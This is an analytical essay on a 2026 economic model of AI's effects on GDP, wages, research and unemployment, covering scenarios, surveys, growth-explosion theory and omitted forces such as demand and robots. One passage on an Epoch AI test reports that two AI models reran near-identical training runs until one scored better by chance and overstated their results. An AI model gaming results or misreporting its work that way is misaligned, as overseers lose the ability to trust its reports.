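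An increase of 32 percent in research raises the growth rate of ideas by almost 32 percent, but that rate is low to begin with. It goes from 1.67 percent a year to about 2.2 percent at the start of 2030. If research stayed that far above its no-AI path, the ideas stock would eventually rise by

Δ ln A = Δ ln R / 2.86 ≈ 0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098

or about 10 percent. By 2030, it has risen by only 0.6 percent. According to the paper's exact formula, even a sudden and permanent increase of this size would take about 13 years to deliver half of its long-run effect. In the scenario, moreover, most of the increase in research comes in the last two years.

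| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, log gap from the no-AI path | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| Growth of the ideas stock over the past year, percent (1.67 without AI) | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Ideas stock, percent above the no-AI path | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Eventual gain in the ideas stock if the research gap lasted, percent | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10 |

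New ideas therefore account for less than 0.4 percentage points of the 13.4 percent gain in TFP in the extreme scenario, and for about half a percentage point of the 32.4 percent gain in GDP.

The eventual gain would be larger than 10 percent, because more ideas raise GDP and a larger GDP funds more research. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, each round of this loop adds about a third as much as the one before, so the total gain levels off at about 15 percent.

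### Why the effect is so small

The equation itself allows much larger effects. The next table applies the paper's formula to hypothetical increases in research input. It leaves out the further research that a larger GDP would pay for.

| Research input relative to the no-AI path | Ideas stock in 2030 if the increase starts in mid-2026 | If it starts in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times | +1.7 percent | +0.5 percent |
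| 2 times | +5 percent | +1.6 percent |
| 4 times | +14 percent | +5 percent |
| 10 times | +36 percent | +13 percent |

AI's effect on research is small in the scenarios because AI can add to research only by raising GDP. The model assumes AI helps research no more than it helps the average industry, although much of research is cognitive work and AI does almost half of cognitive work in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues argue that physical tasks hold research back. This argument is convincing for drug trials but much less so for software or mathematics. The model also fixes research's share of GDP, which rules out governments and companies spending more on research if AI made it more productive.

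The other important omission is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In the model, a larger ideas stock makes people more productive but does not make AI more capable, cheaper or more widely used. Korinek and colleagues say that the gain per instance they choose for each scenario already includes the gains from self-improvement. Anthropic states that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, but nothing in the model produces such AI. Anyone who expects it has to estimate its effects separately and enter them as assumptions.

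The gain per instance also cannot represent an intelligence explosion by itself. In the extreme scenario it rises in a straight line, whereas self-improvement would make it accelerate. Even a huge gain would have a limited effect, because AI still does only 30 percent of labor tasks. Doubling the log gain in 2030 from 0.80 to 1.6 would raise the TFP gain, excluding new ideas, from 13 to 23 percent, and an infinite gain would raise it to 49 percent. To exceed that, a user would also have to increase the share of work that AI does.

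The paper calls its innovation effects "likely a lower bound". More than one reviewer of the draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, and Anthropic lists this among the criticisms that remain open. However, the model increases the estimated effect of research by assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that a new idea raises productivity throughout the economy as soon as someone finds it. A new material or medicine often takes years to reach the market, so even a large increase in discoveries in 2029 might add little to GDP by 2030.

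### When research automation leads to explosive growth

Two of the paper's authors have worked on models with stronger feedback. Jones co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate increases without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

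When research tasks are complements and machines take over only some of them, the tasks left to humans limit progress. A single step of automation then raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is permanently faster but still steady, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

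Full automation can cause an explosion. If machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving, the result is Type I. If they do all research, the result can be Type II, because ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. In its simplest form, this process follows the equation

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

and it explodes only if φ is above zero. An explosion in this mathematical sense can still be slow. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and φ is 0.5, output becomes infinite only after 100 years. If φ is below zero, growth slows down even though machines do all the research. Bloom and his coauthors' estimate of 3.1 for 1 − φ puts φ at −2.1.

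Aghion, Jones and Jones also show that growth can explode without complete automation if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, compared with 0.5 in the 2026 paper. Let α be the share of goods production that machines do and β their share of research. In the simplest case, growth explodes if

β / ((1 − α) × (1 − φ)) > 1.

If φ is 0.5, automating half of research and half of goods production is enough for growth to explode, since the left side is then 2. When φ is −2.1, the same automation gives 0.32, which is too low. Even if machines did all research, they would also have to do about 68 percent of goods production before growth exploded. Jones later noted a mistake in the published proof of this result and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one.

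An AI system might instead improve its own intelligence explosively before it automates the rest of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that output would explode in that case only if physical tasks were not essential, or if the AI could also keep making physical work more productive. They doubt intelligence alone would be enough. For example, the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient a power plant can be, and smarter researchers don't change how many useful discoveries are left to find.

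*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better AI software could speed up chip design, for example, and better chips could speed up AI research. This technological loop reinforces the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" includes only the economic loop, which is too weak to produce explosive growth alone.

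Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a simple test for whether progress would explode once AI has fully automated AI research. Better algorithms would allow more AI researchers to run on the same computers, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. This loop explodes if, in the past, the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research that went into improving them. For the whole economy, the same test compares 1.67 percent growth in ideas with 4.8 percent growth in research, a ratio of 0.35, far below the 1 that an explosion requires. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have to argue that AI research is much more productive than research in general, and show that many AI systems can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI suggests that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion.

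### What AI did in research in 2026

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that AI can increase research in a field by much more than 32 percent. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

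Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. These results are strong evidence that physical tasks do not hold back all research equally. They are much weaker evidence of faster economic growth, because a proof about prime numbers does not make an accountant or an electrician more productive.

In August 2026, before these results, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the pace of discovery across fields in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but had not changed dramatically for optimizations. Optimizations are probably the closest of these to the model's ideas stock, because they directly reduce the cost of doing something. The comparison covers only public discoveries, and METR considers it quite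 plausible that AI companies have made others they have not disclosed.

The most relevant question for recursive self-improvement is whether AI can invent better ways to build AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a method of post-training, the stage that refines an AI model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

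By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Epoch AI's estimate after adjusting for the slowdown was 15 percent, and even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated the results. People would therefore have to check such work carefully.

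Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had difficulty carrying out a good idea, not only coming up with one. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. But other tests had similar results. When the AI company Prime Intellect had agents do AI research without internet access, none of them produced a fundamentally new method. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

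AI already does a great deal of AI research under human direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from fixing errors to running experiments. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. It also said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

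This resembles the partial automation case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which research speeds up but people still limit its pace. A gain of only 0.6 percent in the ideas stock by 2030 looks too low if AI helps other fields as much as it has helped mathematics. But the gains of 14 or 36 percent in the table above would require AI to have multiplied research across the whole economy from mid-2026, and the evidence from that year does not show such an increase.

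## What the model gives for three scenarios and for the public's expectations

The table shows the model's results for the start of 2030 under the three sets of inputs that Korinek and colleagues chose. It gives GDP and wages as percentages above or below the no-AI path.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
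| Average wage | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Cognitive wage | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Net return to capital, percent a year | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
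| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4 percent of the economy's labor tasks, and in half of that use the AI only assists a worker. By 2030 the economy has gained ten extra months' worth of ordinary growth. Anthropic compares this to the impact of the internet and notes that the gain would be hard to see in national statistics.

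In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of cognitive work, but people use it for only a fifth of that work, mostly in place of a worker. GDP grows faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Unemployment stays within its normal range.

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of cognitive work, almost all of it without human involvement, and creates no new tasks for people. Unemployment rises above its annual peaks after the financial crisis (just under 10 percent) and during the pandemic (about 8 percent). The growth rates in the table are log changes, so the extreme scenario's 15.4 means annual growth of 16.6 percent, enough to double GDP in four and a half years.

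### When the scenarios separate

All three scenarios start from the same amount of AI use in mid-2026, and their S-shaped curves diverge slowly at first. By a rough calculation from the paper's equations, GDP at the start of 2028 is about 1 percent above its no-AI path in the modest scenario, 2.5 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues write that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. For GDP, about four fifths of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios comes after that year.

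The extreme scenario would be visible fairly early, because on the same calculation GDP would grow 6 to 7 percent in 2027 under that scenario. Growth in the modest and substantial scenarios differs by only about one percentage point that year, a gap that an ordinary economic shock could hide.

### Comparison with other estimates

Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover most published predictions. They place the modest scenario near estimates by Daron Acemoglu and by Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD. They place the substantial scenario near 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, such as Briggs and Kodnani's for Goldman Sachs, and near work by Aghion and Bunel.

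These studies use different measures and periods, so the next table converts the scenarios into AI's average contribution to yearly growth. It spreads the 2030 gaps over the six years from 2024, when AI's effects begin in the model. The ranges for the OECD and for Aghion and Bunel, and Acemoglu's figure, are as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

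| AI's contribution to growth, percentage points a year | TFP | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | |
| Modest scenario | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Substantial scenario | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | |
| Goldman Sachs | | 1.5 |
| Extreme scenario | 2.1 | 6.1 |

The grouping is mostly accurate, although the OECD's ranges span the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios rather than matching the modest one. The model's growth is also more uneven than the averages suggest. In the substantial scenario, AI adds 3.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2029, more than twice the pace Goldman Sachs expected.

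The paper wrongly lists the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection among those comparable to the substantial scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, that projection is a GDP gain of only 1.5 percent by 2035, slightly less than the gain in the modest scenario by 2030.

For the extreme scenario, the closest comparisons are models of AI that can do nearly everything people do. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate, a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, with 2024 scenarios by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP grows 18 percent a year. That growth is close to the extreme scenario's, but *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes wages as collapsing in the Korinek and Suh scenarios, because AI can eventually do all work and human labor is no longer scarce. In the extreme scenario, AI has automated 27 percent of labor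 tasks, people are still needed for the rest, and the average wage rises. Epoch AI's GATE model produces even faster growth, but with much more automation.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth, whereas the models above calculate it from assumptions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Few of the invited experts took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this changed the results little.

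Participants forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, and also how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the slow case a probability of 39 percent, the moderate case 47 percent and the rapid case 14 percent.

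The forecasts are for average growth over the five years to the end of 2029. The last three rows of the table show the model's scenarios on the same measure, using a conversion that is not in the paper.

| Average GDP growth, 2025–2029, percent a year | Main forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 |
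| Modest scenario | 2.3 | |
| Substantial scenario | 3.6 | |
| Extreme scenario | 7.9 | |

The main forecasts are slightly above the modest scenario. Even if forecasters assume rapid progress, they expect only about as much growth as in the substantial scenario. Yet the AI they are asked to imagine is more capable than the AI in the extreme scenario, which cannot do physical work. The economists mostly cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity.

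The model can represent this view with slower diffusion. If the extreme scenario's diffusion share reached 0.2 in 2030 instead of 0.6, average growth would be about 4 percent a year, close to the forecasts for rapid progress.

The economists also expect a different kind of job loss from the extreme scenario, in which everyone put out of work by AI is still looking for a job. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is about 5 percent, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. They also expect rapid progress to lower the share of adults who work or look for work from 61.0 to 59.3 percent. Together, these changes would leave about 4 percent fewer people with jobs than in their main forecast. In the extreme scenario, 8.4 percent fewer people work than would without AI.

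Karger and colleagues find that forecasters disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. That supports separating capability from use, savings and automation. But the forecasts predate most of the AI advances of 2026, so the same people might give higher numbers today.

### Doubts about the extreme and modest scenarios

Anthropic reports that some reviewers of the draft thought the most extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the most modest one understated what the data already show.

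Ben Moll, one of the economists who commented on the draft, dismisses predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade in an essay with Alex Imas, described in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026). They note that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario reaches that rate in 2029, but reaching it for one year is a much weaker claim than sustaining it for 15.

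Moll lists five conditions for a growth explosion:

- Automation spreads far faster than it ever has.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- Total demand keeps up with output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself.

The extreme scenario assumes the first condition, since its diffusion share rises sixfold in three and a half years. It does not require the second, because growth still passes 15 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means buyers spend less on the tasks AI makes cheaper. The second condition would matter much more over 15 years, because spending would shift further toward tasks that AI has not improved.

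Some evidence supports the complaint about the modest scenario. Firms' adoption of AI and forecast spending on AI infrastructure both exceed what the scenario requires, but employment data do not yet contradict the scenario.

### The survey of US adults

Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, 2026, to find out which inputs the public would choose. They weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income.

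The first question listed eight tasks and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The table gives the answers for four of them.

| Percent of adults who think AI can do the task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53 | 65 | 75 | 19 |
| Build and maintain a working software product | 24 | 38 | 58 | 27 |
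| Run a small online business with no employees | 19 | 32 | 52 | 32 |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12 | 22 | 39 | 40 |

About as many people expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 as expect it never to make one. Respondents answered the survey before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis that autumn, so a survey today might give different results.

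For the tasks AI can do, the other questions covered what share people will regularly use it for, whether it will do them alone, and how much time it saves. They also covered how many months someone who loses a job to AI will need to find work in a different occupation.

### From answers to inputs

The table shows how each of an invented respondent's answers becomes an input to the model, alongside the results for everyone who answered that question.

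| Input | The respondent's answer | Value | Survey median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass (m) | AI will be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Diffusion share (d) | People will use AI for 25 to 49 percent of what it can do | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Automation share (ψ) | Mixed answers for five tasks | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
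| Gain per instance (a), in logs | A suitable task takes about half the time | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| Search discount (μ) | A new job takes 7 to 12 months | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 |

The researchers assume that the eight tasks together represent 95 percent of cognitive work. Cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of the economy's labor tasks, so six of the eight tasks give an affected mass of 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.624 = 0.44.

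For the automation share, a task counts as 1 if AI does it alone, 0.5 if AI does most of it and a worker checks, and 0 if a worker does most of it with AI's help. The average excludes tasks that people will still do without AI. The respondent expects AI to do one task alone and most of two others, expects workers to do most of the fourth with AI's help, and expects no AI in the fifth. The average over the remaining four tasks is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.50.

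Halving the time doubles productivity, which is a log gain of ln 2 = 0.69. The survey gave about three months as the normal length of a job search, so the search discount is its normal value of 0.17 multiplied by 3 and divided by the number of months in the answer. The midpoint of the answer is 9.5 months, which gives a discount of 0.17 × 3 / 9.5 = 0.054.

If everyone stayed employed, these inputs would put GDP about 13 percent above its no-AI path in 2030. If the same person had said that AI saves "a little" time instead of half, the figure would be about 8 percent. The difference matters because the middle respondent in the survey is almost exactly on the border between those two answers, so the researchers interpolate between them to get the median gain of 0.44, a time saving of about a third.

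### What the answers imply

Korinek and his coauthors ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. They left out respondents who had been randomly chosen to answer about 2027 instead, as well as anyone who was unsure about any of the questions.

| Result in 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
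| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 8.6 | 3 to 19 | 8.3 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 5.3 | 3 to 10 | 5.4 |
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | 2.6 | 0 to 13 | 2.1 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 57.2 | 55 to 59 | 56.1 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 | −3.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 4.6 | 4 to 6 | 4.6 |

The median answers give results close to those of the substantial scenario, but from different inputs. They imply that people use AI for 17.6 percent of labor tasks (0.44 × 0.40), compared with 12 percent in the scenario, and that 47 percent of AI use is automation, compared with 75 percent. The higher use and lower automation nearly cancel, so after accounting for new tasks, people lose 6.2 percent of labor tasks on the median answers and 6.75 percent in the scenario.

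Part of the match comes from the researchers' choices. The survey had no questions about new human tasks, capital supply, wage rigidity or how fast employers advertise jobs, so the researchers used the substantial scenario's values for these in every run.

Anthropic's website gives rounder and slightly higher numbers. With the typical respondent's answers, it reports a GDP gain of 10 percent and unemployment of around 5 percent. The difference is probably due to whether the median is taken before or after running the model. Based on a calculation from the paper's equations, running the model once on the five median answers gives a GDP gain of 10 to 11 percent. Running it for each person and then taking the median gives 8.6 percent. The 8.6 percent figure is lower because the model multiplies the inputs, so a single low answer is enough to make a person's result small.

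Respondents' answers varied widely. A quarter imply a GDP gain of 3 percent or less, and another quarter imply a gain of 19 percent or more. Around 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

### How well the mapping works

Another survey question can be used to check the affected mass. It asked employed people what share of their working hours goes to tasks that AI will be able to do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent, while the task list implies 71 percent for the same group.

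The question about working hours is closer to what the affected mass measures, because it weights tasks by the time people spend on them. The task list weights its eight items equally, so Nobel-level discovery counts for as much cognitive work as routine emails and documents. Using 27 percent would lower m from 0.44 to 0.17, below even the modest scenario's value, and the GDP gain implied by the median answers would fall to about 4 percent.

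But the 27 percent is probably too low. By Anthropic's conservative measure of observed exposure, AI already covered 22 percent of the work in cognitive occupations in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues point out that people often expect new technology to affect other jobs more than their own. The public's actual view of AI's reach is somewhere between the two figures, and using one rather than the other changes the result by more than half.

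The answers about job searches fit the model less well. The median respondent expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, which corresponds to a search discount of 0.064. In the model, a cognitive worker with that discount who has to leave the cognitive group has at most a 4.9 percent chance each month of finding a job outside it (0.064 × 0.76). Half of these workers would still be looking after 14 months, even if other occupations had far more openings than applicants. In normal conditions, it would take more than four years for half of them to find a job.

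For half to succeed within eight months, the search discount would have to be at least 0.11, so the conversion makes the public look more pessimistic about changing occupation than it is. One reason is that the formula ties a discount of 0.17 to the normal search of three months, and that normal search includes everyone who finds work in their old field. The comparison is not exact, because respondents may have been thinking of moves that are easy in the model, such as from software development to nursing.

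Two other questions don't exactly match the model inputs they are used for. The question about time savings is about today's AI, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. The question about use asks for the share of tasks that people will regularly use AI for, but the diffusion share is the share of individual instances of those tasks in which they use it. If someone expects people to use AI for 40 percent of suitable tasks, but only half of the time, the diffusion share should be 0.20 instead of 0.40. The first mismatch probably makes the results too low, and the second too high.

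A more serious problem affects the roughly 30 percent of respondents who expect AI to save no time. The researchers code this answer as a gain of zero, even if the person said AI makes work slower, reasoning that people could avoid such losses by not using AI. But they keep these respondents' answers about use and automation. With a gain of zero and the median answers to the other questions, the paper's equations still give a GDP about 5 percent higher and an average wage about 3 percent lower, because firms replace workers with capital even though doing so saves them nothing.

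By the model's own logic, those firms would not do this, because the extra demand raises the rental rate relative to the wage, so a worker would be cheaper. The answers of people who think AI saves no time should therefore imply a GDP gain of about zero. Since these people make up more than a quarter of respondents, the bottom of the range for the middle half would fall from 3 percent to about zero. The median would change much less, because most of them are already below it.

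The model derived these GDP and unemployment figures from the answers of 3,259 respondents. They are not the respondents' own forecasts. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast was average GDP growth of 2.4 percent a year to the end of 2029. The model's median GDP gain of 8.6 percent implies about 3.7 percent a year on the same measure. The two surveys were several months apart and had different respondents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many Americans expect capable AI without expecting the growth that the model derives from it.

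### How Anthropic's own employees answered

The same five researchers asked Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

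A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the model's results for Anthropic employees and the public. The answers of the 1,334 employees imply median GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. The employees' median is slightly higher than the growth in the scenario that some reviewers saw only as a thought experiment.

Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap, according to the summary. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of other Americans. These answers come from experience, but Anthropic's staff do unusual work, much of it programming, and have early access to the best models. Nolan reports a similar explanation from Moll, that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from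 their own corner of the technology industry to the whole economy. The survey cannot show whether staff are overgeneralizing in this way or seeing early what other workplaces will see later.

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link is about equally strong in each. The researchers therefore have data on the unemployment people expect, and comparing it with the rates the model derives for the same people would test the mapping more directly than any of the checks above.

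## Forces the model leaves out

The model treats workers and capital as uniform and omits any feedback from research to AI. It also leaves out consumer demand, business cycles, financial disruption, robotics, politics and catastrophe, as well as the value of using AI at home, most of which GDP would not count. Nor does it include improvements in how well machines do tasks they already did before 2024, which would add to growth and could help sustain the labor share. Anthropic plans to address many of its reviewers' criticisms in later versions, but in November its *Economics* page still listed the September scenarios.

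### Consumer demand

In the model, GDP is whatever the economy can produce with its capital and the people who have jobs, and buyers always take all of it. Nolan objects that when many people lose their jobs or income, they normally spend less, which damages the economy further. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this. Their model has no slow-moving prices apart from the cognitive wage, so job losses cannot reduce demand and cause more job losses.

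If the model included demand, GDP would be the smaller of what firms can produce and what people, firms and governments want to buy. Suppose spending in the substantial scenario were 2 percent too low to buy everything firms could produce. GDP would then be about 6 percent above its no-AI path instead of 8.3 percent. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment would be about one percentage point higher, at 5.6 percent.

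Some economists think much worse outcomes are possible. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's blog, describes an economy in which most people cannot afford what firms produce and the rich already have all they want. Firms respond by cutting production and investment, so output falls even though the economy could produce more than before. The essay also cites work by Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces saving until the capital stock shrinks. The 2026 model rules this out by assuming that a higher return always leads to more capital.

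A collapse in demand does not fit the three main scenarios well. Total labor income in 2030 is no lower than it would be without AI, so workers as a group could buy at least as much. The scenarios also need a great deal of investment, close to all of GDP in 2029 in the extreme one, so excess demand seems more likely than a shortfall. The danger is greater where AI saves little and capital is scarce. In the paper's example of this, labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Demand could also fall short if frightened office workers cut their spending before electricians and nurses' aides raised theirs.

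### Data-center construction

The model also leaves out the demand that data-center construction creates, an omission that several reviewers asked Anthropic to make clearer. In the model, a data center matters only as part of the capital stock, but in reality builders and suppliers earn income from it before it opens. The newsletter *Economic Outlook* describes such investment as raising demand now and capacity later.

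Economists disagree about the size of this effect. Estevao (2026) argues in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that US growth would have been markedly weaker without AI. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI spending alone kept the country out of recession. He thinks high share prices, which make shareholders feel richer, have supported spending more than AI investment has.

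Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives estimates of $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027 for the largest cloud companies' capital spending. The increase is about 1 percent of US GDP. Some of it will pay for imported chips and foreign sites, which add nothing to US GDP, but the rest could noticeably raise growth in 2027 and lower unemployment. The modest and substantial scenarios would then be even harder to tell apart by that year's growth. The boost to growth would end once construction stopped increasing, and a fall in construction would reduce GDP.

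### Recessions and financial crises

Construction could fall sharply if AI companies earn less than they expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capital spending, which was $380 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, Nolan reports that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, to $0.68.

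In the model's terms, a financial crisis would reduce the supply of capital. If investors in the substantial scenario supplied 5 percent less capital at every rental rate, the average wage would be about 1 percent lower and GDP about half a percent lower. These figures come from the paper's equations, under the assumption that everyone stays employed. They leave out the effect of people spending less after losing money on their shares, which would probably do more harm by 2030 than the smaller supply of capital.

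An ordinary recession would also make it harder for workers to change occupations, because employers would advertise fewer jobs. The central bank could cut interest rates, but it would first have to work out whether weak hiring came from low demand or from automation. In a paper on AI and monetary policy, Lenzu argues that AI is likely to change how inflation and economic activity behave, so policymakers may have to interpret business cycles differently.

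### Robots

The 34 percent wage gain in other occupations in the extreme scenario depends on the assumption that physical work still needs people.

The model can include robots by letting capital take over some tasks in other occupations, just as it takes over cognitive tasks. The next table shows the results for the extreme scenario if a robot costs 26 percent less than a worker, the same saving as in the modest scenario, and each group keeps the number of workers it has in the paper. Only the first row comes from the paper.

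| Share of other occupations' tasks done by robots | Wage in other occupations, percent above the no-AI path | GDP, percent above the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 32 |
| 10 percent | 19 | 39 |
| 20 percent | 4 | 46 |

The wage gain disappears when robots do about 22 percent of these tasks. GDP rises further, but only if the economy can supply even more capital than the extreme scenario requires.

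If robots did 20 percent of the tasks, the model would show lower unemployment. Other occupations would need fewer additional people, so the target for cognitive employment would fall by 14 percent instead of 23, and fewer people would have to change groups. That result would be misleading, because drivers who lose their jobs to robots would switch at once to other work in their group in the model.

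Evidence from 2026 suggests that robots will not reach the calculation's 22 percent before 2030. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The 22 percent in the calculation is about 8 percent of all job tasks, so reaching it would take nearly as long.

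The extreme scenario's higher wages would make robots only slightly more attractive, because capital also becomes more expensive. The combined effect is like a 13 percent cut in the price of robots. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean report on the study, states that even a 20 percent cut would raise the share of work that robots can do more cheaply than people to only 0.8 percent. In the report's example, robots can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

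The 40-year figure depends on robot prices falling by about 3 percent a year, for a total fall of 70 percent. At 20 percent a year, the same fall would take between five and six years. In the Bank of England lecture, Korinek listed self-replicating robots that devalue physical labor among the developments to expect "soon". If robots build other robots, past prices are a poor guide to future ones. Leaving robots out is therefore reasonable up to 2030 but would be hard to defend in a ten-year forecast.

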